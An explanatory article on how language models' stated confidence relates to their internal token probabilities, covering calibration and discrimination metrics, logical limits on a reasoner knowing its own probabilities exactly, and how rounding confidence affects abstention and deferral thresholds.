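# How precisely AI systems can know their own confidence, and why precision limits matter

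## What it means for an AI system to know its own confidence

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives some wrong answers, and these usually read just like the right ones. People who rely on a model therefore also want an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. They can look for one in the probabilities the model computes, or they can ask the model to write a number, but the two often disagree.

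Suppose a user asks a model what the capital of Australia is and how sure it is of the answer. The model writes "Canberra" and then "95% confident". An engineer with a log of the computation finds that, when the answer began, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.83 as the next piece of text and "Sydney" most of the rest. The 95% is itself text, which the model produced a moment later because the user asked for it. Whether either number is the model's confidence depends partly on where it comes from.

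### Where the two numbers come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. The model turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the other tokens. From the last vector it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (The vocabulary is large: about 152,000 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026).) A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

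pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / (exp(x₁/T) + … + exp(xₙ/T))

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, T is the temperature, which the user sets, and pₖ is the *token probability*. At T = 1, pₖ is normally the probability the model learned to give in training. Lowering T exaggerates the differences between tokens, and raising it reduces them. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only candidates, a probability of 0.83 at T = 1 would become 0.96 at T = 0.5 and 0.69 at T = 2.

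The software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds only that token to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. When the model writes how confident it is, its input contains the question, the word "Canberra" and the request for a confidence figure, but not the number 0.83.

Some information about how the model arrived at "Canberra" can still reach the point where it writes "95%", because the vectors computed at earlier tokens stay available to later ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms a representation of confidence just after the answer and draws on it later when it writes a confidence rating. They also found that this representation accounts for variation in the rating that token probabilities don't explain. If that is right, the 95% may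 be a separate evaluation of the answer, and it is not necessarily a mistake that it differs from 0.83.

But ordinary training does little to make the written number accurate. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models do not observe their internal states during training and can learn only indirect associations with them. Geiping then trained several models to answer questions about those states, such as what probability they had given to the next token, and they learned most but not all of the question types.

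A model's *stated confidence* is the number or phrase it writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. Many papers call it verbalized or verbal confidence. The prompt writer chooses the format. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Whatever the format, the model samples its stated confidence the same way it samples any other text. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, treats the figure as a token with its own probability distribution. A model that wrote "95" might have given "95" a probability of 0.5 and "90" a probability of 0.3, so another run could have produced "90".

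### What counts as the internal probability

An *internal probability* is a probability that researchers read from the model's computation rather than from its description of itself. They usually use the token probability, because the model already computes it when generating an answer. For an answer of several tokens, they have to combine several probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean so that long answers do not score low merely for being long.

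Token probability is a flawed measure of confidence because it depends on wording. If a model might start its answer with either "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", the probability of "Canberra" as the first token drops, even though both openings give the same answer. Models that write out their reasoning first have the opposite problem, because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time they state it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that answer tokens can then show artificially high confidence whatever the quality of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the confidence of the model gpt-oss-20b in its final answer throughout its reasoning on mathematics problems, and found that it was mostly near 0 or near 1.

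Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. An answer's share of the runs is its *sampling frequency*. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials would have a confidence of about 95%. For one-token answers at T = 1, the sampling frequency approaches the token probability as the number of trials grows. For longer answers the two measures can differ, because a researcher can count different wordings of the same answer together. Sampling requires extra runs, and a small number of runs gives a coarse measure. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) drew ten samples for each question in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, which can only give shares in steps of 0.1.

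*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) proposed a measure closer to what users care about, because it concerns whether the answer is true. The model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is correct. The measure, written P(True), is the probability the model gives to the answer being true. Keeling and Street object to the general idea of reading belief from the probability of a reply such as "True", because a model can also agree by writing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", or it can write "probably". They see no obvious rule for combining the probabilities of all these replies into one degree of belief.

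Researchers can also bypass the output and decode a confidence value from the vectors inside the network. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a probe attached to a model with 2 billion parameters. The probe computes a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers in the final vector and converts it into a probability. It learned the weights from about 75,000 answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can therefore show that the network contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

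It is unclear which of these is the model's confidence. Keeling and Street considered whether language models have credences, the philosopher's term for degrees of belief, and judged the evidence inconclusive. They also found no reliable way to measure credences, even if models have them. Experimenters can still choose one internal measure, name it, and study how the stated number relates to it. In the Canberra case, 0.83 is a definite fact about one computation, so experimenters can test the stated 95% against it or against how often such answers are correct.

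### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A model's confidence can be tested against the world in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches success rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot establish it. If a model is 95% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, being right does not show that 95% was the right figure, because 83% would have been just as compatible with the outcome. *Discrimination* is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

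A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and nine are right, its calibration is perfect. But the wrong answer has the same confidence as the rest, so the scores don't help a user find it. If the model instead gives 60% confidence to each of the nine right answers and 50% to the wrong one, its discrimination is perfect, because any cut-off between 50% and 60% isolates the error, but its calibration is very poor.

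Researchers usually measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For discrimination they use the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take ten more invented answers:

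| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs (four right answers at 90% against three wrong ones at 60%), the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

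These values are realistic. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation of the lower end of that range, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

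The two measures also diverge in real systems. When Alves and Vermeersch had their model score its own answers, the scores had a low ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of only 0.57. The probe had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88. With the probe, they could release 62% of the answers without human review and keep 95% of the released answers correct, while the model's own scores let them release none at that accuracy. Rescaling the probe's output then cut its ECE to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers, but this kind of rescaling cannot fix poor discrimination. Their evidence comes from a single small model and mostly from reading-comprehension questions, so the gaps may differ in size for larger models, but the arithmetic that lets the two measures diverge applies to any model.

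Neither measure uses the model's internal probability of 0.83. Several papers use *faithfulness* to mean how closely stated confidence matches internal confidence. For a single assertion, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores it as 1 minus the distance between the two, so the Canberra answer gets 1 − |0.95 − 0.83| = 0.88. That 12-point gap is modest. On a hard multiple-choice test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 points above average token probability. A faithful report can still be badly calibrated. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its internal probability is 0.83, then "83%" accurately reports that probability but overstates how often the model is right.

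A match between a model's stated confidence and its sampling frequency does not prove that the model consulted anything internal, because some questions look hard from their wording alone. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question often did as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A model could use the same cues, and its stated confidence would then rise and fall with its sampling frequency for reasons that anyone reading the question could have found. Researchers use the word *introspection* only for a report that the internal state itself causes.

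*Resolution* is the smallest difference in confidence that a report or a choice reliably shows. On the ten-phrase scale above, internal probabilities of 0.83 and 0.89 both come out as "Highly likely", so the difference between them is lost. A percentage scale can express that difference, but the reports may still be too inconsistent to show it reliably. If a model writes 90% on one run and 95% on the next for the same question, a single report cannot reliably show a difference of five points. In practice the values also bunch together. The self-scores that Alves and Vermeersch collected took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers.

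Poor resolution can hide behind good marks on the other tests. Suppose a model's internal probabilities on some set of questions are well calibrated and spread evenly from 0.80 to 0.90, and the model writes "85%" every time. The report is calibrated, and it is never more than five points from the internal value. It has still erased every distinction within that range. (The word has an older use that invites confusion. Weather forecasters, and both Alves and Vermeersch and Ghosh and colleagues after them, use "resolution" for how far success rates differ between groups of forecasts, which is close to discrimination. Cognitive scientists use it for discrimination as well.)

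### Who relies on these reports

The simplest use of confidence is an abstention rule, under which a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and declines when it is below. With a threshold of 0.9, the system gives the Canberra answer if the rule uses the stated 95% and withholds it if the rule uses the 0.83. How much a wrong decision matters depends on what the answer is for. Deferral rules pass doubtful cases to a person or another model, as in the review scheme of Alves and Vermeersch. These rules work less well when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which the AI's confidence looked much the same whether it was right or wrong. Yona and colleagues add that AI agents need some sense of their own uncertainty to decide when to search for information and how far to trust what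 they find. Overseers, the people or programs that check an AI system's conduct, may also ask the system about itself. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers intervened in the computation of several models and asked each whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered no in all 94 trials with an intervention and in all 96 sham trials without one, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as writing "90%" every time.

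## Whether a reasoner can know its own probabilities exactly

In the Canberra example, the stated 95% was 12 points above the internal 0.83. Better training might narrow that gap, but logicians have shown that even an ideal reasoner, one that makes no errors of logic and has unlimited time, can't know all of its own probabilities exactly. It can know them to within a thousandth or a billionth, but exact knowledge is blocked by sentences that refer to the probability the reasoner assigns them.

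### The probabilistic liar

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." By itself, the statement is harmless. It is true if the reasoner assigns it 29% and false if the reasoner assigns it 30% or 90%. (The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is worse because it can't consistently be true or false.) The problem arises when the reasoner also knows what probability it has assigned.

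Call the sentence G, and write P(G) for the probability that the reasoner gives it. The reasoner can also have beliefs about its own probabilities, so its language needs a symbol for them. In P('G'), the quotation marks show that the reasoner is now talking about the sentence G. Then:

G is true if and only if P('G') < 0.3

By the diagonal lemma, any language that can express basic arithmetic contains sentences like this. The proof works by numbering all the sentences, so that statements about numbers can also be read as statements about sentences.

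Now assume two things about the reasoner. It is *coherent*, which means that it gives provable statements probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, and that its probabilities add up in the usual way. It also knows its probabilities exactly, so whenever P(φ) = x for some sentence φ, it is certain that P('φ') = x. No value of P(G) fits both assumptions:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that P('G') is below 0.3. But this is what G states, so the reasoner is certain of G, and P(G) is 1 after all.
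2. Suppose P(G) is 0.3 or more. The reasoner is then certain that P('G') is not below 0.3, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0 after all.

The same thing happens at any other threshold above 0, up to and including 1. A coherent reasoner that can form such sentences therefore cannot know its own probabilities exactly. The argument is closely related to Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences.

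### Certainty to any finite precision

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how little a reasoner has to give up. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced the result, calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on AI safety. Its researchers wanted to know how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as well as it does.) Their *reflection principle* covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

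if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Whenever the reasoner's probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it does. If it gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.83, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.82 and 0.84, between 0.8299 and 0.8301, and between any other two fractions on either side of 0.83.

This is enough to rule out almost every value for G. If P(G) were 0.29, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 0.3, and the earlier contradiction would return. A value of 0.31 fails in the same way, which leaves exactly 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that its probability lies in any given open interval around 0.3, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. But every such interval includes values on both sides of 0.3, so this certainty doesn't settle whether the probability is below 0.3. The reasoner can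 give a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being 0.3 or slightly above. Since G states that the probability is below 0.3, P(G) is then 0.3, without contradiction.

Closed intervals would bring the contradiction back, because a closed interval can include the threshold as its endpoint. If P(G) is 0.3, it lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1. If the reasoner had to be certain of that, it would be certain that P('G') was not below 0.3, and therefore that G was false. P(G) would then be 0 rather than 0.3.

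The principle also limits how much the reasoner can doubt its own probabilities. If it gives any positive probability to its probability for a statement lying in some closed interval, then that probability does lie there. For example, if its actual probability is 0.83, it must give zero probability to the figure being 0.9 or more. A participant in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found the remaining restriction modest, and compared it to not relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers in programming.

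The last step is to show that some probability function obeys the reflection principle. For each coherent function P, we can list every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies between a and b", and then collect all the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on the list. A function that appears in its own collection obeys the principle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, implies that at least one function appears in its own collection, but the proof gives no way to compute it.

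*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Christiano and his co-authors did not need a definition, since they added P to the language as a new symbol.

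### Whether the reasoner can believe the principle

The reflection principle describes the reasoner from outside, so researchers call it the outer principle. The inner principle is the same general statement, held by the reasoner as a belief about itself. A later result shows that a coherent reasoner can't satisfy both principles. If it obeys the outer one, it must give probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle.

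Call that statement C, and suppose that the reasoner gives it some positive probability. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence H that is true if and only if the reasoner gives positive probability to "C and not H". A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. Assume that C is true and that "C and not H" has positive probability. By the reflection principle, which is part of C, the reasoner is certain that this probability is positive. But that is what H states, so the reasoner is certain of H and gives "C and not H" probability 0. The assumption has defeated itself, so if C is true, "C and not H" has probability 0 and H is false.
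2. Step 1 is a proof, and a coherent reasoner is certain of whatever is provable. It therefore finds "C and not H" exactly as likely as C, which is to say that it gives it positive probability.
3. By the outer principle, the reasoner is certain that this probability is positive. It is then certain of H, and "C and not H" has probability 0, which contradicts step 2.

So the reasoner correctly answers each question about its own probabilities, to any finite precision, but assigns zero probability to the general claim that it is a coherent reasoner with this ability.

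Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, found a similar split with much weaker assumptions. Their basic theory has the usual laws of probability and a rule that everything provable gets probability 1. They tried adding an axiom of introspection, under which a reasoner that is certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. Take a sentence L that amounts to "I am not certain of L". If the reasoner were certain of L, the axiom would make it certain that it was, and hence certain that L is false, which is impossible. This proves that the reasoner is not certain of L, which is what L states. L is therefore provable, so the rule makes the reasoner certain of L, which is a contradiction.

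The contradiction depends on introspection being an axiom, because only then does the rule apply to introspection's consequences. Their proof doesn't rule out that a reasoner could satisfy the condition for every sentence without having it as an axiom. They also showed that the reasoner can't consistently have the axiom that whenever it is not certain of something, it is certain that it is not certain of it. They think the results fit the view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends on other grounds, that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind.

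### An algorithm that learns its own probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the existence proof with an algorithm. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a slow theorem-prover supplies new theorems. Its probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 83 cents means a probability of 0.83. The defining condition is, roughly, that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If the prices contained a lasting error that was easy to describe, including an error about the market's own prices, a trader could exploit it.

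The introspection theorem makes this precise. Take a sequence of sentences, one for each day n, that a computer can generate efficiently, and a lower limit aₙ and an upper limit bₙ for each day. Choose any efficiently computable margin δₙ that is always positive and shrinks towards zero. Then there is an error εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
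- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the limits are 0.7 and 0.9 and the margin on some late day is 0.02. If the inductor's probability for that day's sentence is between 0.72 and 0.88, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that this probability is within the limits. If it is below 0.68 or above 0.92, the inductor assigns that claim a probability near 0. The theorem gives no guarantee for probabilities within 0.02 of either limit. The margin shrinks as the days pass but never reaches zero.

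A self-referential sentence can leave a reasoner unable to tell whether its own probability is above or below a threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow, the scanner will find that you give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become almost sure that the claim is true, your probability is above 80% and the claim is about to be false, so you should lower it. If you become fairly sure that the claim is false, your probability is low and the claim is about to be true, so you should raise it. As 10am approaches, your probability moves above and below 80% by smaller and smaller amounts, until you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

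A logical inductor does the same. The share pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 80 cents, so traders buy it below that price and sell it above. The rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so traders can't switch suddenly from buying to selling, and the price settles extremely close to 80 cents. To any efficient trader, the price then looks 80% likely to be just below 80 cents and 20% likely to be just above. This is consistent with the introspection theorem, because if the price stayed outside the margin around 80 cents, the inductor would be nearly certain which side it was on, and that would push the price towards $0 or $1.

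Computability weakens the guarantee, however. The theorem concerns long sequences of sentences, and for a single sentence on a single day the error εₙ may be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

### Whether people know their own degrees of belief

People fall well short of these ideals. *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief* (Dogramaci, 2016) observes that outside a casino nobody can honestly give an exact number for how strongly they believe something, although they can tell high from low and recognise a rough fifty-fifty. Philosophers disagree about how people can tell even this much. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of degrees of belief, argued in 1926 that people can't measure their degrees of belief by how strongly they feel them, because their firmest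 beliefs often come with almost no feeling. He held that a degree of belief is a disposition to act, such as a readiness to bet at certain odds.

Dogramaci accepts the point about feelings but suggests that people can judge their degrees of belief from the words they think in. Someone who wonders whether Ed is late, and finds herself thinking "probably", can conclude that she has a fairly high degree of belief that he is. Phrases such as "twice as likely" or "five to one" express finer differences. Dogramaci grants that introspection becomes less reliable as the gradations get finer, and doesn't explain how people could check that their degrees of belief add up in cases that don't divide neatly, such as the chances of two sports teams.

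*Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush, 2016) rejects a long-standing argument that it is irrational to be wrong or unsure about one's own degrees of belief. According to the argument, such a person would accept bets that are certain to lose her money. For example, suppose Ann's degree of belief in some claim is 0.83, but she is only 60% sure that it is 0.83. She would think it fair to sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if her degree of belief is 0.83. Since it is 0.83, she has to pay the $1 and loses 40 cents.

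Roush compares this to betting on a coin that has already landed heads but is hidden from the bettor. Someone who is 60% sure of heads and sells a heads ticket for 60 cents also loses 40 cents, and the loss shows ignorance rather than irrationality. A loss counts as sure only if it occurs in every outcome relevant to the bet, and for all Ann knew, her degree of belief could have been different.

A subtler version of the argument depends on a rule called Self-Respect, which says that if I suppose my degree of belief in a claim is x, my degree of belief in the claim under that supposition must be x. If Ann believes a claim to degree 0.7 but is certain that her degree is 0.9, the rule commits her to two prices for the same bet, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference. Roush proposes a different rule, No Gratuitous Interference, under which supposing that she has a certain degree of belief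 in the claim doesn't by itself change how strongly she believes it. Ann then bets at 0.7 throughout, so nobody can exploit her, though she is still badly wrong about her own degree of belief. Roush's rule doesn't apply when she has other beliefs about probabilities that bear on the claim. Roush points out that this excludes self-referential sentences of the liar type, so the argument doesn't affect the earlier contradiction.

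Uncertainty about one's own beliefs can even be useful. Roush's example is an employer who may have an unconscious bias against women. If she is certain that she has none, she takes no precautions. If she is unsure, she removes names from the applications, at some small cost. Roush gives illustrative payoffs for the quality of the hire and for being right about oneself, which add up as follows:

| | Certain that she is unbiased | Unsure |
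|---|---|---|
| She is unbiased | 4 | 1 |
| She is biased | −3 | 3 |

Being unsure avoids the worst outcome, and with these numbers it gives a better average outcome whenever the chance of bias is above one third. More burdensome precautions could reverse this.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, doubt that a reasoner who acts much can remain ignorant of its own probabilities in this way. In their example, a woman knows that if a coin lands heads, she will become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will still give heads a 50% probability but won't be sure that she does, because she will think it equally likely that she is certain of heads. A bookmaker can make her lose 50 cents however the coin lands. Before the toss, he buys a $1 heads ticket from her for 50 cents. Afterwards, she posts her new price for heads tickets. If the price is $1, the coin landed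 heads, and he collects on his ticket. If it is 50 cents, the coin landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets at that price.

But she can see the price too. She would post 50 cents only after tails, so when she notices she is about to post it, she can infer that the coin landed tails and refuse to buy. This saves her money, but she is then no longer ignorant about herself. If the bookmaker must choose all his bets in advance, he can't exploit her even if she remains ignorant. Zollman and Dorst leave open which set-up is the right test of rationality.

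They conclude that a person can stay unsure of her degrees of belief only if the link between belief and action is noisy. In one model from cognitive science, the mind consults a belief of strength 0.83 by drawing samples, each with an 83% chance of being a yes. With ten samples, she gets eight or nine yeses only about 61% of the time, and the share of yeses has a standard deviation of 0.12. A thousand samples would reduce that to 0.012. Such noise limits self-knowledge far more than the liar sentence does, and it affects ordinary beliefs.

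### What the theorems leave unexplained

These theorems don't explain why a chatbot rounds its confidence to 95%. They rule out perfect precision, but an ideal reasoner could still be certain that its probability was 0.83 to within a millionth. The contradiction also depends on sentences that refer to their own probability, which ordinary claims like "Canberra is the capital of Australia" don't do. Game theorists routinely model players who are certain of their own probabilities without contradiction, using formal languages in which no sentence can refer to itself.

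The proofs also assume coherence, which language models lack, since their probabilities depend on wording. No theorem prevents a model from being certain that its probability for G is 0.2 while still giving G a probability of 0.2, although this would be a mistake in logic. The favourable results don't apply to language models either, because a network trained to predict text is not a logical inductor.

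Someone could ask a chatbot a self-referential question, such as how likely it is, in percent, that the number in its reply will be below 80. If it writes 95, the correct answer is 0, and if it writes 10, the correct answer is 100. Its best policy is to write 79 on four runs out of five and 80 on the other. The number is then below 80 on 80% of runs, and the average reply is 79.2, so over many runs the self-reference causes an error of less than one percentage point. By comparison, rounding to the nearest five can cause an error of up to 2.5 points on any question.

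## What rounding a probability costs when a decision depends on it

Rounding a probability to the nearest five points often makes no difference. A user who is merely curious about a model's confidence learns about the same from 95% as from 93%. But if a program releases every answer with at least 95% confidence and withholds the rest, rounding 93% to 95% releases an answer that would have been withheld. The harm from rounding depends on where the threshold is and how bad a wrong decision would be.

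### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. The model should therefore answer when p exceeds the threshold t and abstain otherwise.

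Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed including this rule in test questions, so that the prompt states the penalty for an error. They suggested thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper misprints the middle penalty as 2.) If the internal probability of 0.83 for the Canberra answer is also its real chance of being right, giving the answer has an expected score of 0.08/0.25 = 0.32 points at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.9 the expected score is −0.7 points, but a model using its stated 95% would calculate it as 0.5.

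Most tests of language models have no penalty for errors, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and a guess can only help the score. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much this can distort a ranking. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same answers give o4-mini an average of −0.56 points and GPT-5-mini −0.05. Even GPT-5-mini would have scored slightly higher by declining every question, and four stronger models also scored below zero when the prompt announced penalties of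 3 or 9 points.

C. K. Chow published the threshold rule in 1970, long before language models, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets the penalty at 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification. Classifying a case then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should reject the case if p is no higher than 1 − c. This is the same rule with t = 1 − c. The rule can also be written as partial credit, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their 2026 experiments because they found it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess needs to be more than 75% likely to be right.

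Chow's rule assumes that the system has the right probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. By the same reasoning, an operator whose model is overconfident about medicine but not about geography could set a higher threshold for medical questions.

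### When someone else can take the case

A system that can pass a case to a person or another model has a third option. Suppose this helper is right with probability h, and consulting the helper costs k, measured on a scale where the difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1. With partial credit, the three options have simple values:

- answering is worth p;
- abstaining is worth t;
- deferring is worth h − k.

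The system should choose the option with the highest expected payoff. If it must either answer or defer, it should answer when its probability of being correct is above h − k, where h is the helper's probability of being correct and k is the fee for deferring. Chow's rule gives the same threshold if the rejection cost is the helper's error rate plus the fee. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that can vary by case. Deferral requires this because a helper is better at some cases than at others.

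If a reviewer is right 97% of the time and each review carries a penalty of 0.02, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.95. If the reviewer is right on only 80% of tax questions, the threshold for those falls to 0.78. At a probability of 0.83, the model should therefore answer a tax question itself but defer most other questions. A good decision requires good estimates of how likely both the reviewer and the model are to be right. An operator who overestimates the reviewer's accuracy by three points sets the threshold three points too high, however precisely the model reports its confidence. Using the reviewer's overall accuracy can cause this error if the questions that are hard for the model are also hard for people.

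### Why small errors matter more at high thresholds

If a model answers when its real chance of being right is three points below the threshold, the expected loss is 0.03/(1 − t). This grows quickly as the threshold approaches 1:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected loss from answering 3 points below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.30 |
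| 0.95 | 19 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.00 |

To keep the expected loss on any one question below 0.1 points, the model's probability has to be accurate to within 5 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5, half a percentage point at 0.95, and a tenth of a percentage point at 0.99.

Abstaining when the probability of being right is three percentage points above the threshold loses as much expected score as answering when it is three percentage points below. But abstaining can never lose more than 1 point, the value of a right answer, while the expected loss from answering can approach the full penalty for a wrong one.

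The steep rise in the table depends on the unit of measurement. On the penalty scale, a right answer is always worth 1 point, while the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 99. On the partial-credit scale, the three-point mistake loses 0.03 at every threshold. The two scales always lead to the same action, but they suit different situations. The penalty scale fits better when the threshold is high because errors are very harmful, as with a drug dose, and precision then matters a great deal. The partial-credit scale fits better when the threshold is high because abstaining does almost no harm, as when the user can easily look up the fact. In that case there is little to gain from answering, and imprecision does little damage.

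### Where the threshold falls on the scale

A probability estimate can be far off without affecting a decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the system classifies a case whether its probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. They used this to train classifiers that learn only which side of the threshold a case is on, without estimating its probability.

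If everyone knows the decision threshold in advance, a yes-or-no report of whether the model's confidence exceeds it is enough. A finer scale becomes useful when the threshold can change, or when people with different thresholds rely on the same report. A hospital that needs 99% reliability learns little from knowing only whether a model's confidence is above 90%.

On the ten-phrase scale described earlier, "Highly likely" covers probabilities from 0.80 to 0.90. If the threshold for answering is 0.80, the system should answer every question in that range, and if it is 0.90, it should answer none of them. In both cases, the phrase is as useful as the exact probability. If the threshold is 0.85, the system should answer only some of these questions, but the phrase doesn't distinguish them, so the system has to treat them all alike.

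The best policy is then to answer all of them if their average success rate is above the threshold and otherwise to answer none. If the probabilities are spread evenly over a level of width w and the threshold is in the middle, half of the decisions are wrong, by w/4 on average. On the penalty scale, the average loss for each question in that level is

w/(8(1 − t))

For "Highly likely" and a threshold of 0.85, the loss is 0.083 points. It applies only to questions at that level, so if one question in five is rated "Highly likely", the average loss over all questions is about 0.017 points.

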